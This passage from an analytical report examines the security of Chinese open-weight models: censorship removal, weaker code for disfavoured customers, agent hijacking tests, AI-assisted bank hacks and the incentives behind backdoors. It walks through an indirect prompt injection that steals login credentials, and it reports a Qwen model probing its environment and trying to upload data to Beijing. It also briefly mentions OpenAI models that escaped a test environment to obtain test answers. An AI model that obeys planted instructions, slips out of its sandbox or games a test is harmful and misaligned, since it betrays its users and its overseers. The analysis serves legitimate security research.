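Because the weights are public, other companies can try to remove the alignment. Interpretic edited Qwen3.8-27B's weights and cut censored answers from 98 to 4. Hirundo uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, further training that makes a model lose one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. On Hirundo's own 500-question benchmark, the share of censored or Party-line answers from Qwen3-Coder fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Luria reports that the share fell from 89.8% to 2.8%. Both companies tested their own products, and their results don't show that the new answers are correct.

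A model that has been altered to stop refusing questions can still favour Beijing in its answers. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined versions of Qwen that other people had altered to answer everything. One no longer refused sensitive questions but often gave extremely pro-Party answers that played down human rights concerns, especially in Chinese. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing than the original, but that the old lean can still appear.

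Removing a model's political alignment can also help show whether that alignment causes the weaker code. If it does, the gap should close. After Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder this way, none of the three gaps was still statistically significant, and the model wrote working apps on ten other tasks about as often as before. This is some of the best evidence that political alignment is the cause.

This evidence is not conclusive. The original gap was barely significant, so it could have lost significance by chance. Hirundo would also have needed to retrain a third copy in some unrelated way, to check that not just any retraining closes the gap. And in one of the other comparisons in Hirundo's appendix, the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the effect had moved from the country to the type of organisation, which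 would be odd if Party loyalty were the whole cause.

### Sabotage, side effect or chance

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked CrowdStrike's findings to a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". The case for deliberate sabotage is that the flaws appear in code written for Beijing's opponents and are hard to spot. Booz Allen stresses that the code passed standard review and failed only under security testing.

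AI-written code often contains flaws that scanners miss, though. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran had people review 90 programs, written by both Western and Chinese models, from categories in which the scanners had found nothing. The reviewers found a real vulnerability in 24 of them, so a flaw that escapes a scanner is weak evidence of malice.

The flaws that CrowdStrike describes would also be of little use to a spy. In one example, R1 wrote a payment program for a Tibetan bank and put secret values in the code, where an attacker could exploit them. But the program was not valid PHP, the language the task required, so the bank could not have used it as written. A saboteur would want a working program with a predictable flaw, and would not want the model to draw attention by refusing nearly half of the requests for Falun Gong. These studies can't rule out a very careful saboteur who settled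 for a slight increase in ordinary mistakes, which nobody could prove was deliberate.

CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training to write insecure code is unlikely. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes others. A model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad in political answers may behave badly whenever the name appears, even in a programming task. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also thinks the weaker code is more likely an unintended effect of China's content rules.

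This would explain why R1 did worst for the Islamic State, a group that almost any training would teach it to treat as bad. It also fits one of Booz Allen's examples. When MiniMax was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning cited a rule against helping with military work, but it wrote the code anyway. The code was buggier than usual and tried to load six software packages that did not exist. The rule bans military help in general and doesn't mention China, so ordinary safety training may have the same side effect as political training.

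Political alignment alone can't be enough to make a model write weaker code, because Kimi refused sensitive requests and cited Chinese law but wrote code of the same quality for the US government. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, raises the more mundane possibility that R1's training data included much more good code from American projects than from Tibetan ones.

Chance and sensitivity to wording probably explain part of the rest. American customers got the safest code from R1 in 2025 and the more vulnerable code from three other Chinese models in 2026. Both findings could be true because the models are different, but noise could also produce the disagreement. Any real gap in R1's code on topics Beijing forbids seems most likely to be a side effect. For American government customers, only the Qwen3-Coder results are large enough to need an explanation, and they come from two companies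 with a commercial interest in the findings.

A fairly simple experiment would test the side-effect theory. Researchers could take an American open-weight model and train one copy to give Party-line answers to political questions, using no code. They would train another copy on the same amount of neutral text. If only the Party-line copy then wrote weaker code for Tibetans, political alignment would be enough to cause the gap without sabotage. The prompts should include places such as Nepal, to check whether any small country has the same effect, and researchers should count a program as vulnerable only if they can exploit it. They would need about 410 programs per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike found.

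Testing for sabotage means comparing the kinds of flaws in code written for different customers. Careless mistakes should vary each time and resemble those the model makes for anyone else. An exploitable flaw that kept appearing for one customer but almost never for others would look planted. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all counted or scored flaws, but none has published this comparison.

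## How easily the models are hijacked or misused

A model can endanger its user even if its developer planted nothing in it. If it follows strangers' instructions too readily, anyone who can get a message in front of it, whether a thief or a Chinese spy, can turn it against its user. In 2025 the US government found DeepSeek's models much more vulnerable to this than American ones, though at least one newer Chinese model does better. Another fear is that criminals will use the models to attack other people, as someone did to several South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

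### From a planted instruction to a stolen password

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, including the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email. It has only patterns learned in training to determine which instructions to follow.

Suppose the engineer in Milan has an agent that can read and send email and open files. An attacker emails the engineer a fake delivery notice. Near the bottom, the attacker has added a paragraph saying that the mailbox needs a security check and that any AI assistant should send the saved login details to a certain address. The next morning, the engineer asks the agent to summarize new mail. The agent's software fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its instructions, it writes a command to email the login details, which the software carries out. The engineer gets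 a normal summary and may notice nothing.

Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no access to the model's training. It also differs from jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user.

American models have the weakness too. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, analyses a public contest to hijack AI agents. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, though the more capable models were not always more robust. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true. Users of a poorly defended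 model may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against other models.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Two results became the standard evidence that Chinese models are insecure.

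In the hijacking tests, agents worked on a user's tasks in a simulated environment that also contained malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details.

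When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

There is good reason to be careful with both numbers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' own services. It almost certainly couldn't do that with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so it may have compared DeepSeek models without added filters to American services that have them. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between self-hosting DeepSeek and buying access to GPT-5, but it is a poor guide to how well the two developers train their models or how safe DeepSeek's own app is.

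The evaluation also included only one Chinese developer's models and no open-weight models from Europe, so it can't show whether the weakness is typical of Chinese models, of open-weight models or just of DeepSeek.

A ratio of 12 also exaggerates the difference for a persistent attacker, because the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that each malicious email has a 2% chance of hijacking an American agent and a 24% chance of hijacking a DeepSeek agent, regardless of earlier attempts. After 20 emails, the chance of at least one hijacking is 33% for the American agent and 99.6% for the DeepSeek agent. After 100, it is 87% and practically 100%. CAISI had concluded from early experiments that repeated attempts may give more realistic results. An agent that can't send email without the engineer's approval is probably safer than one that has no such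 limit but uses a model that is harder to hijack.

The sponsor is another reason to read the results cautiously. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by saying "American AI dominates" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The same announcement reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use and repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's claims, so it promoted American models as well as reporting security findings. None of this makes the measurements wrong. A slanted choice of test questions could not easily explain a gap between 94% and 8%, though the difference in filters might explain some of it.

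Criminals who download the weights don't need to jailbreak the model, because they can edit the weights to remove its refusals altogether. This method, known as abliteration, also works on American open-weight models. The 94% figure matters more to a business like Airbnb, which puts a model in front of the public and doesn't want customers to make it produce something embarrassing or illegal.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

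The best evidence on newer models is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI put agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in all three. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each model and measured how often that attack worked on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI also had an automated system repeatedly generate new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, with the instruction placed in only one type of location, so it gives a rough ranking at best. The comparison was again uneven, which CAISI acknowledged this time. The American models had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as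 they would if a company hosted them itself.

So Z.ai has narrowed the gap considerably, but it's unclear whether DeepSeek and Moonshot have. CAISI's security tests in July also included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and it judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on the model's abilities and political censorship but not on hijacking. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found the model about eight months behind the American frontier in general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but the contest had already shown that ability is a poor guide to robustness. CAISI hasn't published a new version of the 12-fold comparison, and the 2026 tests are too different to calculate one from.

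If Beijing wanted agents that were easy to hijack, it would be odd for the hardest one to hijack, GLM-5.2, to come from Z.ai, a company that Washington accuses of helping the Chinese military. More likely, some models resist hijacking better because defending a model takes staff and testing, and some developers have put more of both into it. The July report also makes CAISI more believable, since CAISI's sponsor would not have chosen this result.

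GLM-5.2's protection against misuse was patchier. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without saying what the exploit was for. An attacker who left out the purpose would therefore not need a jailbreak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

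### The South Korean bank breaches

On September 30, 2026, news broke that hackers had breached several South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the attack affected at least seven financial institutions and at least 68,000 people, and called it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers. The attacker got their names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

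CrowdStrike, the company that had tested DeepSeek's code for Tibetan customers, investigated and found that the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing tool from China. Penetration testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX does this autonomously, using a language model to choose the steps, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as that model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from Elon Musk's xAI, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

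CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it has not linked the attacks to any known group, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker wrote prompts in Chinese and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. In another session, the attacker asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher from a university in Guangdong, after first entering a birth date that would make the person 19. These details may be false, but so far they suggest a thief rather than an intelligence service.

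The press accounts don't make clear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's weights or used its hosted service. The difference is important because DeepSeek can close an account but can't recall a download. It is also unclear how much the choice of a Chinese model mattered, since some of the work went through American products and the attacker might have managed with those alone. A campaign that looks more like espionage also combined Chinese and American products. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an unprotected directory of 2,431 files on a server in Hong Kong, with operators' notes in Chinese. The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek together to break into government systems, according to *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026).

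### How well the newest models can hack

The clearest evidence concerns GLM-5.3, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.4. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights.

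Anthropic's tests found that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this comparison, but others agree about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by CAISI that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once,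 the best result Irregular has seen from an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows more concretely what such a score means. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over, in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company with a competent security team should be harder to break into, though a small firm with old software and nobody monitoring its network might not be.

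Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index. This gap is roughly the time defenders have to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Anthropic tried to use such a gap by giving its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

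### When the defender needs the open model

Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools, not only the organisations that a few American companies select. It also added safeguards to GLM-5.3 that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics told the reporters Baptista and Chen that these safeguards are hard to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

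The best example on Z.ai's side is an American incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. To investigate, Hugging Face had to show an AI model the actual attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". According to TechNode, it finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house.

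Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes this as a warning against judging models good or bad by country. Under a ban on Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the tools that had just failed. This is a strong argument against a complete ban, but it depends on the lack of a good substitute. An American open-weight model of the same quality would have worked as well, and so would a closed model whose developer gave verified investigators looser safeguards.

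The permissiveness that helped Hugging Face is also what CAISI and Anthropic criticise, because a model that will analyse malicious code for an investigator will usually do so for a thief. But restricting downloads in one country would not affect both equally. Hugging Face would have obeyed an American ban, while whoever robbed the Korean banks could have kept using DeepSeek.

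## Whether one discovered backdoor would destroy trust

No existing test can rule out a carefully hidden backdoor, so people who doubt that Chinese models contain one tend to argue from incentives. Their argument has no well-known author or standard wording.

When Alibaba publishes a Qwen model, copies spread to thousands of computers it doesn't control. Alibaba can't recall or quietly repair them, and researchers can examine the same file for decades with improving tools. If one found a backdoor, others could confirm it by downloading the official file, so Alibaba couldn't blame a stranger for uploading an altered copy. Foreign customers would drop Qwen, and probably DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM too, because the same Chinese laws apply to all four developers. China would lose its position in the world's AI market, and a rational state would not risk that to steal some files.

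### The argument as a calculation

On this view, planting a backdoor pays only if

$$G > p \cdot L$$

Here *G* is the expected gain from the backdoor, *p* is the probability that someone discovers it and convinces the world that China planted it, and *L* is what China would then lose.

*G* counts only what the backdoor adds to what Chinese spies can get in other ways, which helps the argument because they have other ways to get a lot. In 2024 American agencies blamed Chinese state hackers for breaking into several US phone companies. The hackers did this, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, without a backdoor in an AI model. An agency that can get a contractor's files through an unpatched router has little reason to risk Alibaba's foreign business by using a backdoor to get them.

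Suppose a backdoor in a popular model would yield intelligence worth $2 billion, and exposure would cost China $50 billion. Planting it is worth it only if *p*, the chance of exposure, is below 4%. If *p* is 20%, the expected loss is $10 billion, five times the gain. These numbers and all those in the table are invented. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Invented case | Gain *G* ($bn) | Chance *p* | Loss *L* ($bn) | Expected loss *p·L* ($bn) | Does it pay? |
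|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that works against many users | 2 | 20% | 50 | 10 | No |
| Trigger limited to a few targets | 1 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Flaw that people find 20% of the time but blame on China only one time in ten | 2 | 2% | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| Decision by an agency that feels a tenth of the loss | 2 | 20% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Backdoor kept for a war | 5 | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | Yes |

How much comfort the argument offers depends on how realistic the last four rows are.

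### Where the assumptions are weak

A backdoor triggered only by one company's name is much less likely to be discovered, but it is also less useful, because the spy gets nothing from other users. It is therefore worthwhile only if the few targets are very valuable. The most valuable targets, such as weapons makers and intelligence agencies, are the least likely to run a Chinese model knowingly, though they might unknowingly run one inside a product with an American name.

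The discovery of a backdoor would do China little harm if most experts thought the flaw was an accident. Flaws in Huawei's equipment have been explained this way before. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy about a decade earlier. Vodafone replied that the supposed backdoor was Telnet, a common tool for remote maintenance that Huawei had failed to remove after development. The same year, the board overseeing Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment reported serious defects in the company's software. Britain's cybersecurity agency attributed them to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. Both judgements may well be right, but a spy would also want a deliberate flaw to look like an accident.

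Language models make this kind of disguise easier. Park and Shih (2026), in *Margin of Safety #60*, an investors' newsletter on security, describe a model that learns to favour certain software packages or coding patterns whose weaknesses its makers already know. Every coding model favours some packages and patterns, so an investigator would have trouble proving that anyone chose them maliciously. A Chinese lab accused of planting a backdoor could also claim that an outsider had tampered with its training data. Park and Shih note that American labs are exposed to this because they buy training data from crowdsourcing platforms that do little vetting, so a foreign government could get paid for submitting examples that influence a model.

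An intelligence agency would get the files stolen through a backdoor in Alibaba's models, while Alibaba would lose customers if the backdoor were discovered. Alibaba therefore has good reason to refuse a request to install one, but Chinese law gives it little power to do so. The argument that China would not risk losing users' trust treats the country as one actor that weighs its gains against its losses. The agency would hesitate only if the country's leaders held it responsible for the commercial damage.

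The United States took a similar risk when the National Security Agency collected foreigners' data from American internet companies. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the revelations could cost American cloud companies $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The losses seem to have been smaller than people feared, since annual revenue at Amazon's cloud business roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016. Some foreign customers surely left or never came, but most had no comparable alternative.

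In a war over Taiwan, China would lose most of its American customers whatever its models did, so being caught using a backdoor would do it almost no further harm. The backdoor would also need to work only once. Chinese planners seem interested in such options. In February 2024, American agencies warned that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of US infrastructure operators, apparently to disrupt services in a future crisis.

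A backdoor meant for wartime is hard to keep in place, though, because users replace models often. A trigger in a 2026 Qwen model may be useless by 2030, so the developer would have to plant a new one in each generation and risk discovery every time. If each release carries the 5% risk in the table, four releases carry a combined risk of about 19%. The expected loss rises to $9.3 billion, and the plan no longer pays. A backdoor makes more sense against operators that install a model once and keep it for years, as some factories and utilities do with their software.

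A backdoor that no scanner would find could still be exposed by a person. A laboratory's researchers change jobs, publish papers and sometimes move abroad, and one of them could talk. A careful agency would tell very few people. That is feasible, since the blogger who made BadSeek needed only one computer and a weekend, but training a huge model takes a large team, and somebody might notice an odd step at the end.

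### What happened when people suspected other products

The longest-running case of a secretly weakened product is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers rigged machines whose messages the two agencies could read. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in February 2020, fifty years later. The customers were governments, some with their own code-breakers, and they had the machines themselves, much as a bank that self-hosts Qwen has the weights.

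Suspicion had become public well before that. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. After his release, Bühler told reporters about his suspicions, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. According to the Post, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Italy, Argentina and Saudi Arabia. Iran, which had the most reason to worry, started buying again almost immediately. The operation continued until 2018.

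The Crypto AG case weakens the argument that one discovered backdoor would destroy trust, because a product whose only purpose was secrecy kept selling after credible public accusations. But it may be a poor guide to AI models, because Crypto AG's customers bought in private and had few independent experts to ask, while thousands of researchers study Qwen and publish what they find.

A backdoor can be as small as one changed number. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. In 2012 somebody had replaced one constant in the firewalls' random-number generator, and whoever knew the secret number behind the new constant could decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. Many cryptographers already suspected the NSA of weakening the generator's design, so the intruder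 may have taken over an existing backdoor. Another piece of unauthorised code let anyone with a certain password log in, and its author had disguised the password as an ordinary line of debugging code.

Nobody noticed the changed constant for about three years. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper's investigators had traced the change to hackers working for the Chinese government, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has confirmed this publicly. Juniper's revenue grew by about 3% in 2016, the year after the announcement. Customers seem to have accepted that Juniper was a victim, and Alibaba would surely ask to be seen the same way if someone found a backdoor in one of its models.

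Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, lost customers on much weaker evidence than a discovered backdoor. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used the software to identify secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its program had picked up the files because they contained malware, and denied helping any government to spy. In 2024 the US government banned sales of its software in the United States. Kaspersky lost most of its US business, but by its own figures its worldwide revenue rose from $698 million in 2017 to $822 million in 2024.

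Huawei's record is similar on a much larger scale. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy. The United States and several allies still shut the company out of their networks. But Huawei remains the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, because many other countries cared more about price and financing. If Huawei was innocent, it would have learned that good behaviour did not protect its US business. The threat of losing customers therefore deters China a little less, because some have already left.

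China behaves the same way as a buyer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The worry had some basis, because some members of Congress wanted such chips to report their location. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20. That October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American export controls and Beijing's wish to support Chinese chip makers also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from fear of spying.

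A year later, China's industry ministry objected to Anthropic's Claude Code, which had been tracking whether people were using it from China (Hale, 2026, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*). The ministry called this a "security back-door vulnerability" and said the tool could send data to a remote server without the user's consent, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*. It told people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one. Alibaba went further and ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from July 10, 2026, but it may have had other reasons, since Anthropic had accused it a month earlier of trying to copy its models.

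In these cases, rival governments acted on suspicion, usually when they also had a commercial or political reason to act. Customers that had no dispute with the supplier were much more forgiving, even when the evidence was stronger.

### An Alibaba model reaches for a server in Beijing

Open-weight AI had its own test in October 2026, in a case close to what self-hosters fear most. The Canadian AI company Cohere described it in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work.

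The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing. Cohere was running the agent in an isolated environment that blocked the upload. On a programmer's laptop with normal network access, the upload would probably have succeeded.

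Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Still, Cohere estimates that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could get up to 100 such calls (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these attempts, the model used an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere read this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of attempts in which the model wrote a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this technique pushes the model towards the behaviour and can't show how often it happens naturally. They have a point,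 since a half-written download command needs an address to make sense. But the model made the original upload attempt without being given the beginning of a command.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers quickly concluded that it came from training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarised reporting by TechCrunch. Models pick up odd habits in the simulated environments where they learn to use tools. Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder, said the company's own models had done this too. An Alibaba model may well have trained on machines that used Alibaba's cloud. After Cohere published its records, one early sceptic reviewed them and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

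The innocent explanation is probably right. A spy would gain nothing from a placeholder string and would be unlikely to choose a storage area in Beijing owned by the model's developer. Cohere, which sells rival models to governments, would also benefit if those governments avoided Chinese ones.

The incident is still a problem for the trust argument. A Chinese model tried to send a file to China, and experts excused it almost at once, before Alibaba had offered any explanation. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Alibaba had still not replied to two technology publications the next day, although people had downloaded the model more than three million times since August. If a real backdoor produced equally rare and untidy behaviour,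 many people would give Alibaba the benefit of the doubt again. In the calculation, *p* would then be much smaller than the chance of discovery.

### What buyers have done

Chinese models kept gaining share despite reports of serious security problems. The reports in 2025 covered DeepSeek's open database in January, the Korean finding on prompts in April, the American government's hijacking tests in September and CrowdStrike's finding of weaker code in November. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% to 30%, by Fedasiuk's figures. Between mid-January and July 2026, American companies tripled the share of their OpenRouter tokens that went to Chinese models.

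Two more reports came out in October 2026. Hirundo's was on weaker code for American defence contractors, and Cohere's followed within a week. In the week to November 22, six of the nine busiest models on OpenRouter were still Chinese, which seems to rule out a mass departure, at least among OpenRouter's customers. These figures can't show whether some companies dropped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in particular, or whether growth would have been faster without the reports. OpenRouter's customers also tend to be developers who shop around for price, and a bank that quietly cancelled a Qwen project would not appear in its figures.

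Price is the obvious reason companies might keep using Chinese models after a backdoor was found. Park and Shih cite early benchmarks from Z.ai in which GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a coding test and cost a sixth as much to run. Companies were already moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). When Washington considered restrictions in July 2026, a group of American startups asked the White House not to limit the use of Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Sharma writes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Companies would have had less reason to lobby for these models if they had expected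 a scandal to force them to switch soon.

Many buyers have responded to the risk by changing how they run the models. Park and Shih describe companies that consider it perfectly safe to host DeepSeek's model themselves but forbid their staff to use its app. Airbnb says it runs mostly on American models and gets a limited set of Chinese ones through approved providers, The Next Web reported. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, has argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Hugging Face went further and used a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate a break-in. These buyers don't need to trust the developer much, so a scandal about the developer might not make them stop using its models.

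Other companies never started using Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, who later co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in spring 2025 that people underestimate how many companies cannot use them, even on their own machines. Willison (2025), discussing Lambert's post, traced the distrust to the secret training data, months before anyone published evidence of weaker code. For such companies, the possibility of a backdoor was enough to rule the models out, so discovering one would do China no further harm with them.

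Many of the remaining users don't know they are using a Chinese model, as the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* points out, so whether they stop using it depends on whether the company that built the application switches to another one.

Switching may not remove the Chinese influence completely either. The American lab Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling from scratch, but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital. A customer who left Kimi for Inkling after a scandal would no longer be running Moonshot's weights, which is a real improvement, but would still have to ask whether that text had passed on anything harmful.

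Trust in these models therefore seems to depend mostly on who the buyer is. Governments and their contractors stop trusting them on suspicion alone. Price-sensitive companies have kept using them despite a series of damaging but ambiguous reports. Nobody has yet had to react to a proven, deliberate backdoor in a Chinese developer's official weights, which would test that trust much harder. Most large companies would probably stop using the models, because they answer to regulators, insurers and their own customers. A startup that hosts the model in isolation might wait for the next version.

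The deterrent is therefore real, but it protects some people better than others. It is a good reason to doubt that China has put a crude backdoor into a model that millions of people download, because someone would probably find it and the loss would be large. It is much less reassuring for a defence contractor, because an attack on a single valuable target can use a narrow trigger and a flaw that looks like a mistake, both of which make *p* very small.

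The deterrent may also change as the models spread. Sharma describes a ministry that could move to an American model within a few months as a shopper rather than a loyal customer. As long as most users are shoppers, a scandal could drive many of them away. As users build more of their own tools and fine-tuned models on Qwen, leaving gets more expensive and fewer will go. China would also have more foreign business at stake by then, so *L* could rise or fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China's foreign AI business is worth $20 billion today and a scandal would drive away 80% of it, a loss of $16 billion. If the business grew to $100 billion but only 10% would leave, the loss would be $10 billion, and Beijing would have less to fear from getting caught.

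## How free models could weaken American dominance of AI

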